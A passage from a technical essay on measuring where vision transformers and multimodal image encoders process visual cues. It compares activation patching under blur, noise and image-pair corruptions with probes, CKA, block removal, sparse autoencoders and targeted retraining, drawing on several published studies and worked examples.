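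The conclusion about the early branch depends on blur and the silhouette producing equal gaps. If the gap had been 2.5 points for blur and 10 for the silhouette, a branch that recovered 1 point from fur texture under both would also have scored 0.40 and 0.10.

A large interaction can come from just one branch. For example, pairing the early branch above with the branch that recovers 0.45 under every corruption gives an interaction of 0.30, all of it due to the early branch. All four fractions are therefore worth reporting.

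Subtraction removes any advantage that a late branch gets from its position, as long as the advantage adds the same amount under both corruptions. If position multiplies the recovery instead, subtraction can mislead. An early branch with 0.20 and 0.10 and a late one with 0.40 and 0.20 have the same preference for blur, but their interaction is −0.10. A ratio deals with this case:

cross ratio = (early, blur × late, silhouette) / (early, silhouette × late, blur)

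This ratio is (0.20 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.40) = 1 for the two branches with the same preference, and (0.40 × 0.45) / (0.10 × 0.15) = 12 for the branches in the table. Multiplying a row or column by any positive number does not change the ratio. The ratio is meaningful only when all four fractions are clearly above zero.

The interaction combines four measurements, so it is noisier than any of them. If each has a standard error of 0.05 and the errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 0.10. The errors are usually correlated, so a bootstrap over whole images gives a better estimate of the standard error. A network with 24 branches has 276 pairs, and the pair with the strongest measured interaction will look strong partly by chance. The researcher should choose the pair on half of the images and measure it on the rest.

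### Recovery maps for 15 corruptions

The maps published by Piórczyński and colleagues in October 2026 allow this kind of comparison across many corruptions. They cover the image encoders of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3-2B and Ovis2-4B, three multimodal models that answer questions about pictures. The corruptions are the 15 from ImageNet-C at the highest severity: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four of weather or brightness, and four "digital" ones (lower contrast, warping, pixelation and JPEG compression).

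For each corruption, the researchers restored one attention or MLP branch at a time, for all image tokens, in 100 images. The encoders have 24 or 32 blocks, so the three maps required about 240,000 restored runs. Replacing a whole block's output always reproduced the clean score exactly, as it must when all later computation depends on that output.

In Qwen2.5-VL, the first block's MLP repaired much of the damage from blur and from the digital corruptions. Piórczyński and colleagues write that it recovers "most" of this damage, but they also report that no branch in this model recovers more than about half of a gap, so the true figure is probably about half at most. Some attention branches in the middle and at the end of the encoder also help with nearly all the corruptions.

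In Ovis2, restoring a group of attention branches at middle depth or the MLPs of the final blocks helps with nearly every corruption. The near-complete recovery from restoring the last MLP is misleading, because doing so replaces nearly the whole hidden state. One way to detect such a case is to measure how much of the difference between the clean and corrupted hidden states remains after restoration. InternVL3 has no comparable group of layers. Its middle blocks each repair a little, and restoring early branches on their own does harm under corruptions such as blur.

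The first MLP of Qwen2.5-VL is the best candidate for a branch with a specific role, but that role is unclear. Handling fine detail would explain the result for blur, but noise masks fine detail too, and the MLP does not stand out under noise. Perhaps its clean output helps under noise but has little effect while so much noise bypasses it in the hidden state. The digital group is no easier to interpret, because it includes both lower contrast across the whole picture and the small blocks left by JPEG compression, which have little in common. Separate maps for each corruption at matched gaps would help more than averages over groups.

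The attention branches that help with nearly everything resemble the invented branch with 0.45 in both columns. For those at the end of Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, the score may be partly due to their position. The scores of the branches at middle depth are harder to explain by position. These branches probably carry general evidence about the scene, which any strong corruption would disturb.

The three models also received the same corruptions but needed repair in different places, so a statement such as "blur damages the first layers" may not hold for every encoder.

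### Missing information or unusual activity

Restoring a branch could help by bringing back information about the scene, or just by returning the activations to their usual range. Piórczyński and colleagues shifted and rescaled the activations to their usual mean and spread. This can only restore the range, because the adjustment is the same for every image and so cannot bring back information about a particular scene.

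Averaged over the 15 corruptions, this correction had little effect. Accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points in InternVL3 and 1.6 in Ovis2, and fell by 1.7 in Qwen2.5-VL. The corruptions themselves had lowered accuracy by an average of 8 to 12 points. The correction helped InternVL3 and Ovis2 much more when the corruption was lower contrast, regaining 7.1 of the 10.2 points that InternVL3 had lost and 9.4 of the 12.4 that Ovis2 had lost. Qwen2.5-VL regained only 0.7 of its 15.5.

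Most of the damage from low contrast in InternVL3 and Ovis2 therefore did not come from lost information. A recovery map for contrast in these models could mainly show which branches bring the activations back to a normal scale, rather than which ones handle faint edges. The same map in Qwen2.5-VL might mean something else.

The researchers also measured how much of the change in activations was the same for all images and tokens. At an early block, this shared part made up at most 30% of the squared change, and it was sizeable only for noise and contrast. For JPEG compression, warping and motion blur, almost all of the change differed from token to token. This is consistent with these corruptions destroying details of the picture, but it does not prove that they do, since random disturbances also differ from token to token.

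Even a much more flexible correction did not help much. The researchers trained a small network on 500 pairs of clean and corrupted images to predict each token's clean activations from its corrupted ones. On 265 other images, this correction restored at most a quarter of the lost accuracy. The network received only one token at a time, so information it failed to restore may still have been recoverable from the rest of the image.

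### The same experiment with another corruption

Kumar S and colleagues ran their single-token experiment with both diffusion noise and blur. Their main finding, that a token's effect is only weakly related to whether its patch overlaps the object, held for both. In the five models with repeated runs, the correlation was between 0.04 and 0.09 under diffusion noise and between −0.02 and 0.05 under blur. But a correlation near zero is easy to reproduce, because an uninformative measure of overlap would produce one under either corruption.

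The recovery from the strongest token moved a good deal more. The table gives averages over repeated runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Diffusion noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.39 (0.16) | 0.44 (0.01) |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.54 (0.38) | 0.80 (0.09) |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.32 (0.11) | 0.51 (0.02) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.95 (0.37) | 0.64 (under 0.01) |
| InternVL | 0.39 (0.22) | 0.32 (0.01) |

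The model with the most powerful single token is LLaVA-1.5 under diffusion noise and Qwen-2.5 under blur. The changes between corruptions for DeepSeek-VL and InternVL could be chance, but the change for LLaVA-NeXT is large compared with the spread over its ten runs. Kumar S and colleagues acknowledge that the corruption procedure affects the size of the effects. They do not describe matching the two corruptions by their gap, so some of the change may come from the strength of the corruption rather than its type. The published comparison covers only the strongest tokens, so it can't show whether different layers became important.

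Salazar, Frank and colleagues compared random noise with plain black and plain white images in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (July 2026). Their model, Qwen3-VL-4B, processes an image's tokens together with those of a question about it. The researchers gave the model one of these useless images and overwrote the question's tokens at every layer with those from a run on the real photograph. If the model answered correctly, the question's tokens must have picked up enough information from the photograph in the earlier run.

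The choice of corruption made little difference for questions about position. When the question was about how two objects are placed relative to each other, the right answer came back in 94.9% of cases with noise, 95.1% with black and 94.7% with white. For the position of one object, the figures were 95.8%, 96.7% and 96.1%. When the model had to name an object, the right answer came back in 81.9% of cases with noise but 91.7% with either black or white, a difference of about 14 of the 144 photographs in that test. Perhaps the noise produced image tokens that suggested other objects, while the blank images produced none that competed with the question's tokens.

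The result changed more when Salazar and colleagues replaced the useless image with a real photograph of another object, so that the question's tokens came from one photograph and the image tokens from another. The model named the object in the photograph that supplied the question's tokens in only 3.3% of 61 pairs of natural photographs. It never did so in 200 pairs of artificial images, although the same kind of patching had recovered every answer with a noise image.

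Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model normally takes the object's identity from the image tokens, and falls back on the question's tokens when the image tokens are useless. In line with this, stopping the final token from drawing on the image tokens did not reduce naming accuracy. They warn that patching into a corrupted image can reveal what a model could do rather than what it normally does.

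That seems right as a warning, but the pairs do not quite show normal use either. They put two sources in conflict, as in the cat with an elephant's skin, and so show which one the network follows. In an ordinary photograph the two sources agree, and both may contribute to the answer.

Something similar could happen inside an image encoder. A branch with a weak trace of the deer's colour might restore "deer" in a grey picture, where no other colour competes with it, but not in a picture of a blue deer. Greying would then show an effect that recolouring doesn't, though both results would be correct.

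*Where Hallucinations Live* (Hegde, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) studied models that report objects absent from a picture. It added noise to the encoded image in 200 test cases and swapped in another real image in 300. The two sets come from different benchmarks, so any difference in results could be due to the questions rather than the corruption. Running both corruptions on the same questions would avoid this.

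On two of the models, they compared noise with three other corruptions: setting half of the image tokens to zero, shuffling the tokens, and blurring the image. They measured how far each corruption moved the hidden states, relative to the length of the clean hidden states.

- In VILA-U, the early disturbance peaked in layer 2 both with noise (0.93) and with half of the tokens set to zero (1.08).
- In Chameleon, it peaked in layer 7 with noise (0.64) and in layer 1 with half of the tokens missing (2.25).
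- Shuffling the tokens caused almost no disturbance in either model, although it changed the token vectors more than any other corruption did.
- Blur produced an early peak in Chameleon but not in VILA-U, whose encoder turns a blurred picture into much the same tokens as a sharp one.

Hegde and colleagues infer that the early layers respond to the content of the tokens regardless of their order. Both corruptions produced an early peak, but in Chameleon the peak moved by six layers from one corruption to the other. The peak measures disturbance, so it cannot show whether the recovery would have moved by six layers too.

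### The off-distribution objection

The usual objection to noise is that it produces off-distribution inputs. A network is trained on photographs, so its later layers may respond to speckle or noisy token vectors in ways they don't in ordinary use. A restored branch may then seem important when it only repairs a failure that the noise created.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, took up this objection, citing Zhang and Nanda's earlier warning that noise can give illusory results. They replaced noise with "semantic image pairs". In a typical pair, one picture shows a puppy lying on grass and the other shows a goat lying on grass, and the model has to choose between "puppy" and "goat". Both pictures are real photographs, so the model processes an ordinary image in each run. The researchers took the pairs from existing collections in which the labels differ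 in one respect: the subject, the action or the object in a scene, the state of a thing, or the expression on a face.

They compared noise with image pairs on BLIP by restoring parts of the component that combines the question with the image. With noise, only the last MLPs had a noticeable effect, much as Palit and colleagues had found, but with image pairs the middle layers mattered too. Pairs made by an image generator, which repainted part of a photograph, gave maps very similar to those from pairs of real photographs.

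This agreement suggests that the result for pairs does not depend on one collection of pictures. Golovanevsky and colleagues also argue that middle layers are known to matter in transformers, but much of that knowledge comes from language models, and using it to judge a method assumes part of what the method should find out. Both maps may also be accurate, because noise compares a puppy with no usable picture, while the pair compares a puppy with a goat. Middle layers that distinguish animals might be of little use on their own when all other information about the picture is missing.

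The restored run is still unusual when both images are real photographs. Inserting a few activations from a puppy photograph into the middle of a run on a goat photograph creates a combination that no single photograph would produce. Using pairs of real photographs reduces this problem because each part of the mixture is familiar on its own.

### What image pairs change

Two photographs of different animals on grass will also differ in the light, the camera angle and the grass itself. Golovanevsky and colleagues accept these differences because, they argue, image encoders cope well with small changes of context. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) object in *V-SEAM* that such pairs, including the generated ones, can change the background or the main object in unintended ways.

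Their alternative is to edit only the part of the picture the question is about. A language model proposes a change, such as red to green, a segmentation program outlines the region, and an image editor repaints it. The researchers checked the results by eye and discarded about 10% because the edit failed or changed other parts of the picture. They then kept only the pictures for which the edit changed the model's answer from right to wrong, so their results describe cases where the edited feature was decisive.

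The layers that Wang and colleagues identified in the two models they tested depended on whether they edited objects, attributes such as colour, or relations between objects. Information about objects mattered mainly around layers 5 to 10, and information about attributes and relations mainly around layers 9 to 15, so the two ranges overlap. This comparison is similar to that of blur with silhouettes, but it distinguishes kinds of meaning rather than kinds of visual cue.

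The main drawback of using image pairs to find which layers handle edges or texture is that the two images differ in many ways at once. A puppy and a goat differ in fur, colour, ears, legs and outline. If restoring a branch brings back the label "puppy", any of these could be responsible. Image pairs are more natural than noise, but they change more cues, and nobody has listed which ones.

Some image pairs come closer to isolating a single cue. Golovanevsky and colleagues grouped the states in one of their collections into colour, shape and texture, though each pair still consists of two different photographs. Salazar and colleagues mirrored pictures to test whether models could tell if an object was on the left or the right. Mirroring preserves every colour, edge and texture and changes only the arrangement, and the models did about equally well on the mirrored pictures. But mirroring can't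 test how a model names animals, because it doesn't change which animal is shown.

One could also photograph suitable pairs. Two shots from a tripod, one in focus and one slightly out of focus, differ as a sharp and a blurred image do, and out-of-focus areas are common in photographs anyway. A sheep before and after shearing differs mostly in texture, although its outline also shrinks. Collecting a few hundred such pairs would take a lot of work, so it might be best to use artificial corruptions for the full map and real pairs to test the few branches that stand out.

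### Checking what information survives

Before doing any patching, an experimenter can check whether a corruption removes the intended cue by training a new classifier on corrupted images and testing it on other images with the same corruption. Because this classifier was trained on the corruption, unfamiliarity cannot explain its errors.

Suppose the original network scores 80% on intact photographs and 40% on blurred ones, while a fresh network of the same design, trained on blurred photographs, scores 70% on blurred ones. Most of the information needed for the task must have survived the blur, so missing information accounts for at most 10 of the 40 lost points. The original network lost the other 30 because it relied on details it didn't need, or because blurred pictures were too unfamiliar. A recovery map for this blur would therefore be weak evidence of which layers hold information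 essential to the task, though it could still show where the original network uses fine detail.

If the fresh classifier succeeds, the information is certainly present, but failure doesn't prove that the information is gone, because the classifier may have had too little training or the wrong design to find it.

Checking a single cue requires images with separate labels for that cue, such as images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. One classifier would be trained to name the shape and another to name the texture. The table gives invented scores for a filter meant to remove texture. With 16 categories, random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

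| Strength of the filter | Texture classifier | Shape classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 85% |
| Weak | 60% | 84% |
| Medium | 15% | 79% |
| Strong | 8% | 45% |

The medium setting is the best for patching because the weak filter leaves most of the texture readable and the strong one cuts success with shape by about half. Testing only one strength would not have shown this difference. Both classifiers should be trained on the filtered images separately at each strength, since a network trained on strongly filtered images may fail on weakly filtered ones.

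Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues did something close to this when they trained networks on repainted photographs. The ordinary ResNet-50 did well on them, but the BagNet limited to tiny squares of each image did badly, so the repainting had evidently destroyed most very local information and preserved much of the larger structure.

Training a network for each strength of each corruption takes a lot of compute. Training a linear probe on a layer's activations for corrupted images takes less, but it tests only for information that is still linearly readable in that layer. Piórczyński and colleagues trained a scene probe on intact images, and its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 57.6% on average over all 15 corruptions and three models. Shifting and rescaling the averaged activations raised it to 84.0%, so more than two thirds of the drop was not due to a loss of information about the scene.

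A probe trained on the corrupted activations could learn the same adjustment, so given enough images it should do about as well or better. The adjustment recovered only 36% of the loss under motion blur and 51% under pixelation, much less than under noise. These two corruptions may have removed more of the scene, or they may have distorted the activations in a way that shifting and rescaling cannot undo. Retraining the probe would partly settle which, because a retrained probe could also learn new combinations of channels.

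## Checking the layers found by other measurements

Suppose the recovery map for blur peaks at the attention branch of block 8. That branch might carry the deer's edges or its fur, or its score might be high partly because it is near the output. Other measurements on the same network can help distinguish these explanations. Some test whether the corruption disturbs a layer, others whether the layer contains the cue, and others whether the output depends on it.

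### Comparing clean and corrupted activations

The check that takes the least compute uses no restored runs. For each layer, the researcher saves the activations h from the clean and corrupted runs and measures how far apart they are.

relative distance = length of (corrupted h − clean h) / length of clean h

cosine similarity = (clean h · corrupted h) / (length of clean h × length of corrupted h)

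Relative distance and cosine similarity can disagree. If the clean vector is (3, 4) and the corrupted one is (6, 8), the relative distance is 1, the same as if the activity had vanished. But the cosine similarity is also 1, which means the direction hasn't changed. Transformer branches normally rescale each token before using it, so a change in length alone may matter very little.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of images. Let X be a table of clean activations with one row per image and one column per channel, and Y the same table for the corrupted images. After subtracting each column's mean,

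CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the corruption preserves the pattern of similarities between images, even if it rotates or rescales all the activations together.

Because CKA subtracts the means, it stays at 1 if a corruption adds the same vector to every image's activations, however long that vector is. CKA is also misleadingly high when there are few images. For unrelated random activations with p channels and n images, it is roughly p/(p + n). With 768 channels, that is 0.88 for 100 images and 0.07 for 10,000. Shuffling the rows of Y, so that each clean image is paired with the wrong corrupted image, gives a baseline for the actual data.

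All three measures capture only how much a corruption disturbs a layer. Each block adds its output to the hidden state, so a large change at one layer may be carried over from earlier layers. If the relative distance is 0.30 after block 7 and 0.31 after block 8, block 8 has the larger value but contributed little to it. Comparing each layer with the one before it helps, but later layers may still respond little to that change, or strongly to a much smaller one elsewhere.

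### Averaging the tokens before comparing them

The result also depends on whether the researcher compares individual tokens or first averages all the tokens in an image. Piórczyński and colleagues did both for 15 corruptions in three multimodal models. They computed each token's shift, the difference between its corrupted and clean activations, and compared the shifts from different images. Individual token shifts were weakly aligned after the first block and nearly at right angles to each other deeper in the encoder, but the shifts averaged over each image were strongly aligned.

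Suppose a corruption shifts every token by the same vector of length 1, plus a random vector of length 5 that differs from token to token. The squared length of a token's shift is about 1 + 25 = 26. Two tokens' shifts have only the shared vector in common, so their cosine similarity is about 1/26, or 0.04. Averaging 196 tokens leaves the shared vector unchanged but reduces the random part's squared length to 25/196, or 0.13. The cosine similarity of two averaged shifts is then 1/1.13, or 0.89.

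Piórczyński and colleagues split the actual shifts in a similar way:

token shift = part shared by all tokens + part specific to the position + part specific to the image + remainder

The squared sizes of these parts, summed over all tokens, add up exactly to the total. The remainder, which varies from token to token within an image, made up a large majority of the total at every layer tested. For averaged tokens, the shared part made up the majority almost everywhere.

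This is why shifting and rescaling the activations closed 65% to 78% of the gap in their scene probe, which used averaged tokens, depending on the model, but changed the gap in the models' own answers by only −4% to 4%.

Some of that contrast may come from the tasks, since telling a night drive from a residential street takes much less detail than answering many questions about a photograph. Still, comparing averaged activations can make a corruption look like a simple shift when the next stage of the network uses the tokens one by one. It seems best to compare activations in the form the next stage receives, which for the final layer of an ordinary vision transformer is the class token alone.

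### Probes for boundaries and depth

A researcher can test whether a layer contains information about edges by labeling each patch of some photographs according to whether a boundary crosses it, then training a linear probe on each layer's tokens to predict the labels. *From Edges to Depth* (April 2026) did this for ViT-B/16, a 12-block vision transformer trained to classify images. A second set of probes predicted how far away each patch was in photographs of rooms. The study also ran both sets of probes on a copy of the network with random weights.

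The table gives results for the linear probes. Average precision measures how well a probe ranks boundary patches above the others. A random ranking would score about 0.34, the share of test patches that contain a boundary.

| Blocks completed | Boundaries, trained network | Boundaries, random weights | Average depth error, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.392 | 112.7 cm |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.597 | 107.6 cm |
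| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 87.5 cm |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 87.8 cm |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 87.5 cm |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 99.2 cm |

The probe reads boundaries best after blocks 5 and 6, and most of the improvement comes in the first three blocks. The control matters because a probe can do fairly well without any learned features, scoring about 0.60 on the random network. By the last block, the trained network scores hardly better than the random one.

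The study concludes that depth is most readable at layer 8, two to three layers after boundaries. The evidence for that order is weak, because the depth error is the same after blocks 5 and 8. When the probe was a small neural network, boundaries were most readable at layers 6 to 7 and depth at layer 6. It is safer to say that both are most readable in the middle of the network.

A low probe score doesn't prove that information is missing. Before the first block, each token is a weighted sum of pixels plus position information, and a linear probe takes another weighted sum. An edge from light to dark pushes that sum one way and an edge from dark to light pushes it the other way, so the probe can't detect both while ignoring plain patches. The first blocks may mainly turn boundary information already present into a form a linear probe can detect.

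*From Edges to Depth* then removed the probe's depth direction from the activations, and the depth error rose by 49% to 165%. This sounds like evidence that the network relies on that direction, but it follows almost entirely from how a linear probe works:

predicted depth = w · h + b

Here w is the vector of the probe's weights and b is a constant. Removing the component of h along w makes w · h zero, so the probe predicts b for every patch of every photograph. If the probe's original predictions were more accurate than predicting b everywhere, its error must rise.

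Removing a random direction instead changes little, because in 768 dimensions a random direction barely overlaps with w. The study reports a change of under 1%, though its own figures imply 9% before the first block and 1.6% at layer 6. This control would give a similar result for almost any working probe. The study acknowledges that removing w shows only that the probe depends on w, and that a claim about classification would require measuring the class logits.

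Its patching experiment has the same limit. It swapped the depth component between 20 pairs of images and measured how later depth probes responded, so it shows how depth information persists but not whether the network needs depth to name an object. There was no intervention on boundaries, so the 0.833 supports only the claim that the middle layers contain boundary information.

### Removing blocks

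Removing part of a network tests whether the output depends on that part at all. This is simple in a vision transformer because each block adds to the hidden state, which passes on unchanged if the block is removed. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) removed single blocks, attention branches and MLP branches from trained networks. They could remove any one of these without a substantial loss of accuracy, except in the case of the first block.

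Accuracy fell gradually as more layers were removed at random, with 25 combinations tried for each number of layers. Larger networks lost less accuracy, and networks pretrained on more images lost more. Removing attention branches reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of MLP branches.

A small loss from one removal therefore doesn't make a block unimportant, since other blocks may compensate, as they do in MambaVision.

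Bhojanapalli and colleagues also show that similarity between activations can understate how much late blocks do. The hidden states after the later blocks were highly correlated with one another, but the class token alone changed slowly at first and rapidly near the end. Blocking attention between patches lowered accuracy a lot in the first few blocks and had relatively little effect in the last few. The late blocks seem to gather information into the class token more than they revise the patches.

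None of this shows which cue a block handles. To find out, a researcher could remove the block and measure how far accuracy falls on line drawings and on ordinary photographs. If accuracy falls 20 points on drawings and 2 on photographs, the block may matter for contours. But the larger drop may also occur because the network was already closer to failure on drawings, so the comparison needs photographs that are about as hard for it, such as ones with lower contrast.

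### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Single units in a vision transformer often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them. It re-expresses a token as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary:

features = the k largest values of W₁(token − c)

reconstructed token = W₂ × features + c

Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and c until the reconstruction is close to the original. Because only k features can be active at once, each feature tends to represent something more specific than a unit does.

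Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), trained these on every layer of three vision transformers and labelled about 6,600 features by hand, 200 per layer. Features for colours and lines were common in the early layers, and features for object parts and whole objects were common in the later ones. One early feature responds to an L-shaped corner only when the grid doesn't split the corner across several patches. A feature in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

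The second layer of the ordinary classifier contains curve detectors that each respond to curves at a particular angle and together cover all angles. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also traces how line detectors combine into a curve detector in layer 2, and how that detector combines with further line detectors into a more complex curve detector in layer 3.

This agrees fairly well with the boundary probes, which improved most over the first three blocks. The agreement provides some independent evidence because people assigned the labels by looking at images, without boundary annotations or corruption. A claim that edges first appear in block 8 would therefore be hard to believe.

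The labels are evidence of what layers contain. The links between features also give some evidence of how features affect later ones and the class score. Kim and colleagues estimate these links from gradients, which approximate how much a later feature or the class score would change if an earlier feature returned to its usual value. They checked the circuits for class scores on 1,500 ImageNet images. On average across circuit sizes, the selected features preserved 94% of the ordinary classifier's score, compared with 30% for randomly selected features. But the curve circuit only explains what activates a curve feature, not whether the "deer" score depends on that feature.

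The method can also give a biased picture of a layer. A label describes only the patches that activate a feature most strongly, and weaker responses may mean something else. People found features in the middle layers harder to interpret, partly because these seemed to represent abstract things such as the gap between two objects. A middle layer with few clear "shape" labels might therefore still handle shape in a form that nobody recognised.

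### Retraining one block

Another approach is to retrain only one block of a network on a small set of corrupted images and see how much accuracy returns. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, tried this on ResNet-26, a convolutional network, using corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 52.6% without retraining, 79.9% after retraining the whole network, and 82.8% after retraining only the first block, which was the best single block to retrain.

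The method was also tested on damage in a known location. Noise was added to the weights of one part of the network, and then the parts were retrained one at a time. The table gives the accuracy after retraining.

| Retrained part | Damage in first block | Damage in second block | Damage in third block | Damage in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Second block | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
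| Third block | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| Everything | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that retraining the damaged part of a network works best. Their results clearly support this for damage in the first two blocks. But when the last layer was damaged, retraining the third block worked just as well as retraining the last layer, so someone using the best repair to locate the damage could have picked the wrong part.

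With a corrupted image, the damage occurs before the first block. If the corruption multiplies the image x by a matrix A that has an inverse, and the first layer multiplies its input by B, then new weights BA⁻¹ undo the corruption exactly:

BA⁻¹(Ax) = Bx

Lee and colleagues use this argument to show why changing the first layer can be enough when changing the last may not be. The first layer could in principle undo Gaussian blur, but blur with σ = 2 leaves only 0.7% of the amplitude of a wave that repeats every four pixels. To restore the wave, the first layer would have to multiply what remains by about 140, and it would multiply any rounding error by the same amount.

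Retraining the first block may therefore work best for blur, noise and many other corruptions, whichever layers normally use the missing cue. Its advantage over retraining the whole network also shrank as Lee and colleagues used more corrupted images, which suggests that part of the advantage came from less overfitting. Retraining shows where new weights can make up for a corruption, but not that the old weights there disturbed, contained or used the cue in any special way.

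The best layers to retrain do differ for other kinds of change. In a CLIP vision transformer, retraining only the initial patch encoding worked best for tissue images from different hospitals, where lighting varies (95.6%, compared with 92.3% for retraining the whole network). For satellite images from different regions and years, retraining the last three blocks gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for the whole network. For corruptions, a more informative test would be whether retraining block 4 does better relative to block 1 under blur than under another corruption that lowers accuracy by the same amount.

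### Comparing a network before and after training

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (June 2026) retrained a whole ViT-B/16 on 10,000 blurred or noisy photographs and looked for what had changed inside. Training on blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. Training on one corruption hardly affected accuracy on the other and did not change accuracy on intact images much, so what the network learned was apparently specific to the corruption.

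To track the prediction through the network, the study applied the final classifier to the class token after every block. On strongly blurred or noisy images, the retrained networks gave the correct class a higher probability than the original network did from the middle or late layers onward. The correct class also became the top prediction at an earlier layer in the retrained networks, and this was clearer for blur than for noise.

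The study suggests that these layers might be responsible for the improvement, but calls for further investigation. Retraining changed every block, so an improvement that becomes visible in block 8 could come from better edge detection in block 2. The final classifier may also work poorly on intermediate class tokens, because it was trained only on the last one. Copying the retrained weights into the original network one block at a time would better test where the improvement came from, although blocks that adapted to each other might not work separately.

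A sparse autoencoder on the second-last block showed almost no change after retraining in the similarity between features for clean and corrupted images. The study takes this as a sign that retraining did not fundamentally alter the network's representations. However, the measurement covers only one block, and a shift that is small on average could still lie in a direction the network uses to distinguish two classes.

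### Where a network uses information and where it is best to change it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the block that activation patching identifies is the best one to modify. They used GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers. For 652 facts, they measured how much restoring each layer's MLP activity recovered the right answer. They then edited one MLP at a time to make the model give a chosen false answer, and measured how well each edit worked.

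If patching found the right place, edits should have worked best where recovery was highest. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between recovery and editing success across facts was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the patching results raised this to 94.8%.

However, patching had little variation to explain. Edits had an average success score of 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects how badly edits to the last layer worked. Hase and colleagues report the same broad conclusion with other editing methods, measures and models, so a ceiling effect is less likely to be the whole explanation.

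They also changed the task to resemble patching more closely, so that the edit had to bring back the right answer when the input was noisy. Recovery did predict success in this version, but the choice of layer still predicted it far better.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found less consistent results in two language models that fill in masked words. Causal tracing, removal of MLPs and a gradient method closely agreed on where the models recall facts. Across layers, editing success had a correlation of 0.98 with the tracing results in LLaDA. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, and edits worked well over a much wider range of layers. The tracing used windows of ten layers, which smooths the results and may make a high correlation more likely.

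The results concern facts in language models, but the reason for the mismatch probably applies to images too. Patching identifies which of the network's existing activity restores the answer. An edit adds a new signal, and it can succeed anywhere that signal reaches the output and outweighs the old one. So if retraining block 8 failed to correct the network's answer on a blurred image, that would be weak evidence against a recovery peak there.

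### When the measurements point to different blocks

Suppose a researcher studies blur in a 12-block vision transformer and gets the hypothetical results below. The researcher also uses a second corruption, high-pass filtering, which removes broad forms but keeps fine detail, and sets its strength so that both corruptions produce equal gaps.

| Measurement | Block 1 | Block 5 | Block 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
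| Boundary probe after the block, average precision | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Recovery from blur, attention branch | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Recovery from high-pass filtering, attention branch | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Lost accuracy regained by retraining the block on blurred images | 70% | 40% | 25% |

The probe points to block 5, recovery to block 8 and retraining to block 1, but these results don't contradict one another. Boundaries are easiest to read from block 5's output, to which all of the first five blocks contribute. Block 8's attention branch carries something that blur removes and that the answer depends on. Recovery there is much lower under high-pass filtering, so fine detail is a more likely explanation than a general advantage from being late in the network. Block 1 can learn to offset the blur, but this is weak evidence of what it did before retraining.

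These measurements don't show whether the network uses boundary information when it names an animal. The early blocks may find edges, which block 5 assembles into boundaries and block 8 passes to the class token. The measurements would fit equally well if block 8 passed on information about fur and the boundary information went unused.

The boundary probe's weights at block 5 define a direction, so the researcher can restore the clean values along only that direction in the blurred run. If this recovers 0.30 of the gap, while changes of the same size in random directions recover 0.02, the network's answer depends on information along the boundary direction. The researcher can then repeat the restoration while holding block 8's attention output at its corrupted value. If recovery drops to 0.05, most of the effect passes through block 8's attention.

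Even then, the direction might also respond to fur, since furry patches contain many small edges. Repeating the test on photographs after smoothing their texture with a bilateral filter would help rule this out. If the recovery persists, the researcher can reasonably say that the network uses boundary information from block 5 through block 8's attention. If restoring the boundary direction does no better than restoring random directions, the result supports only the claim that block 8's attention carries some fine detail that matters for the answer.
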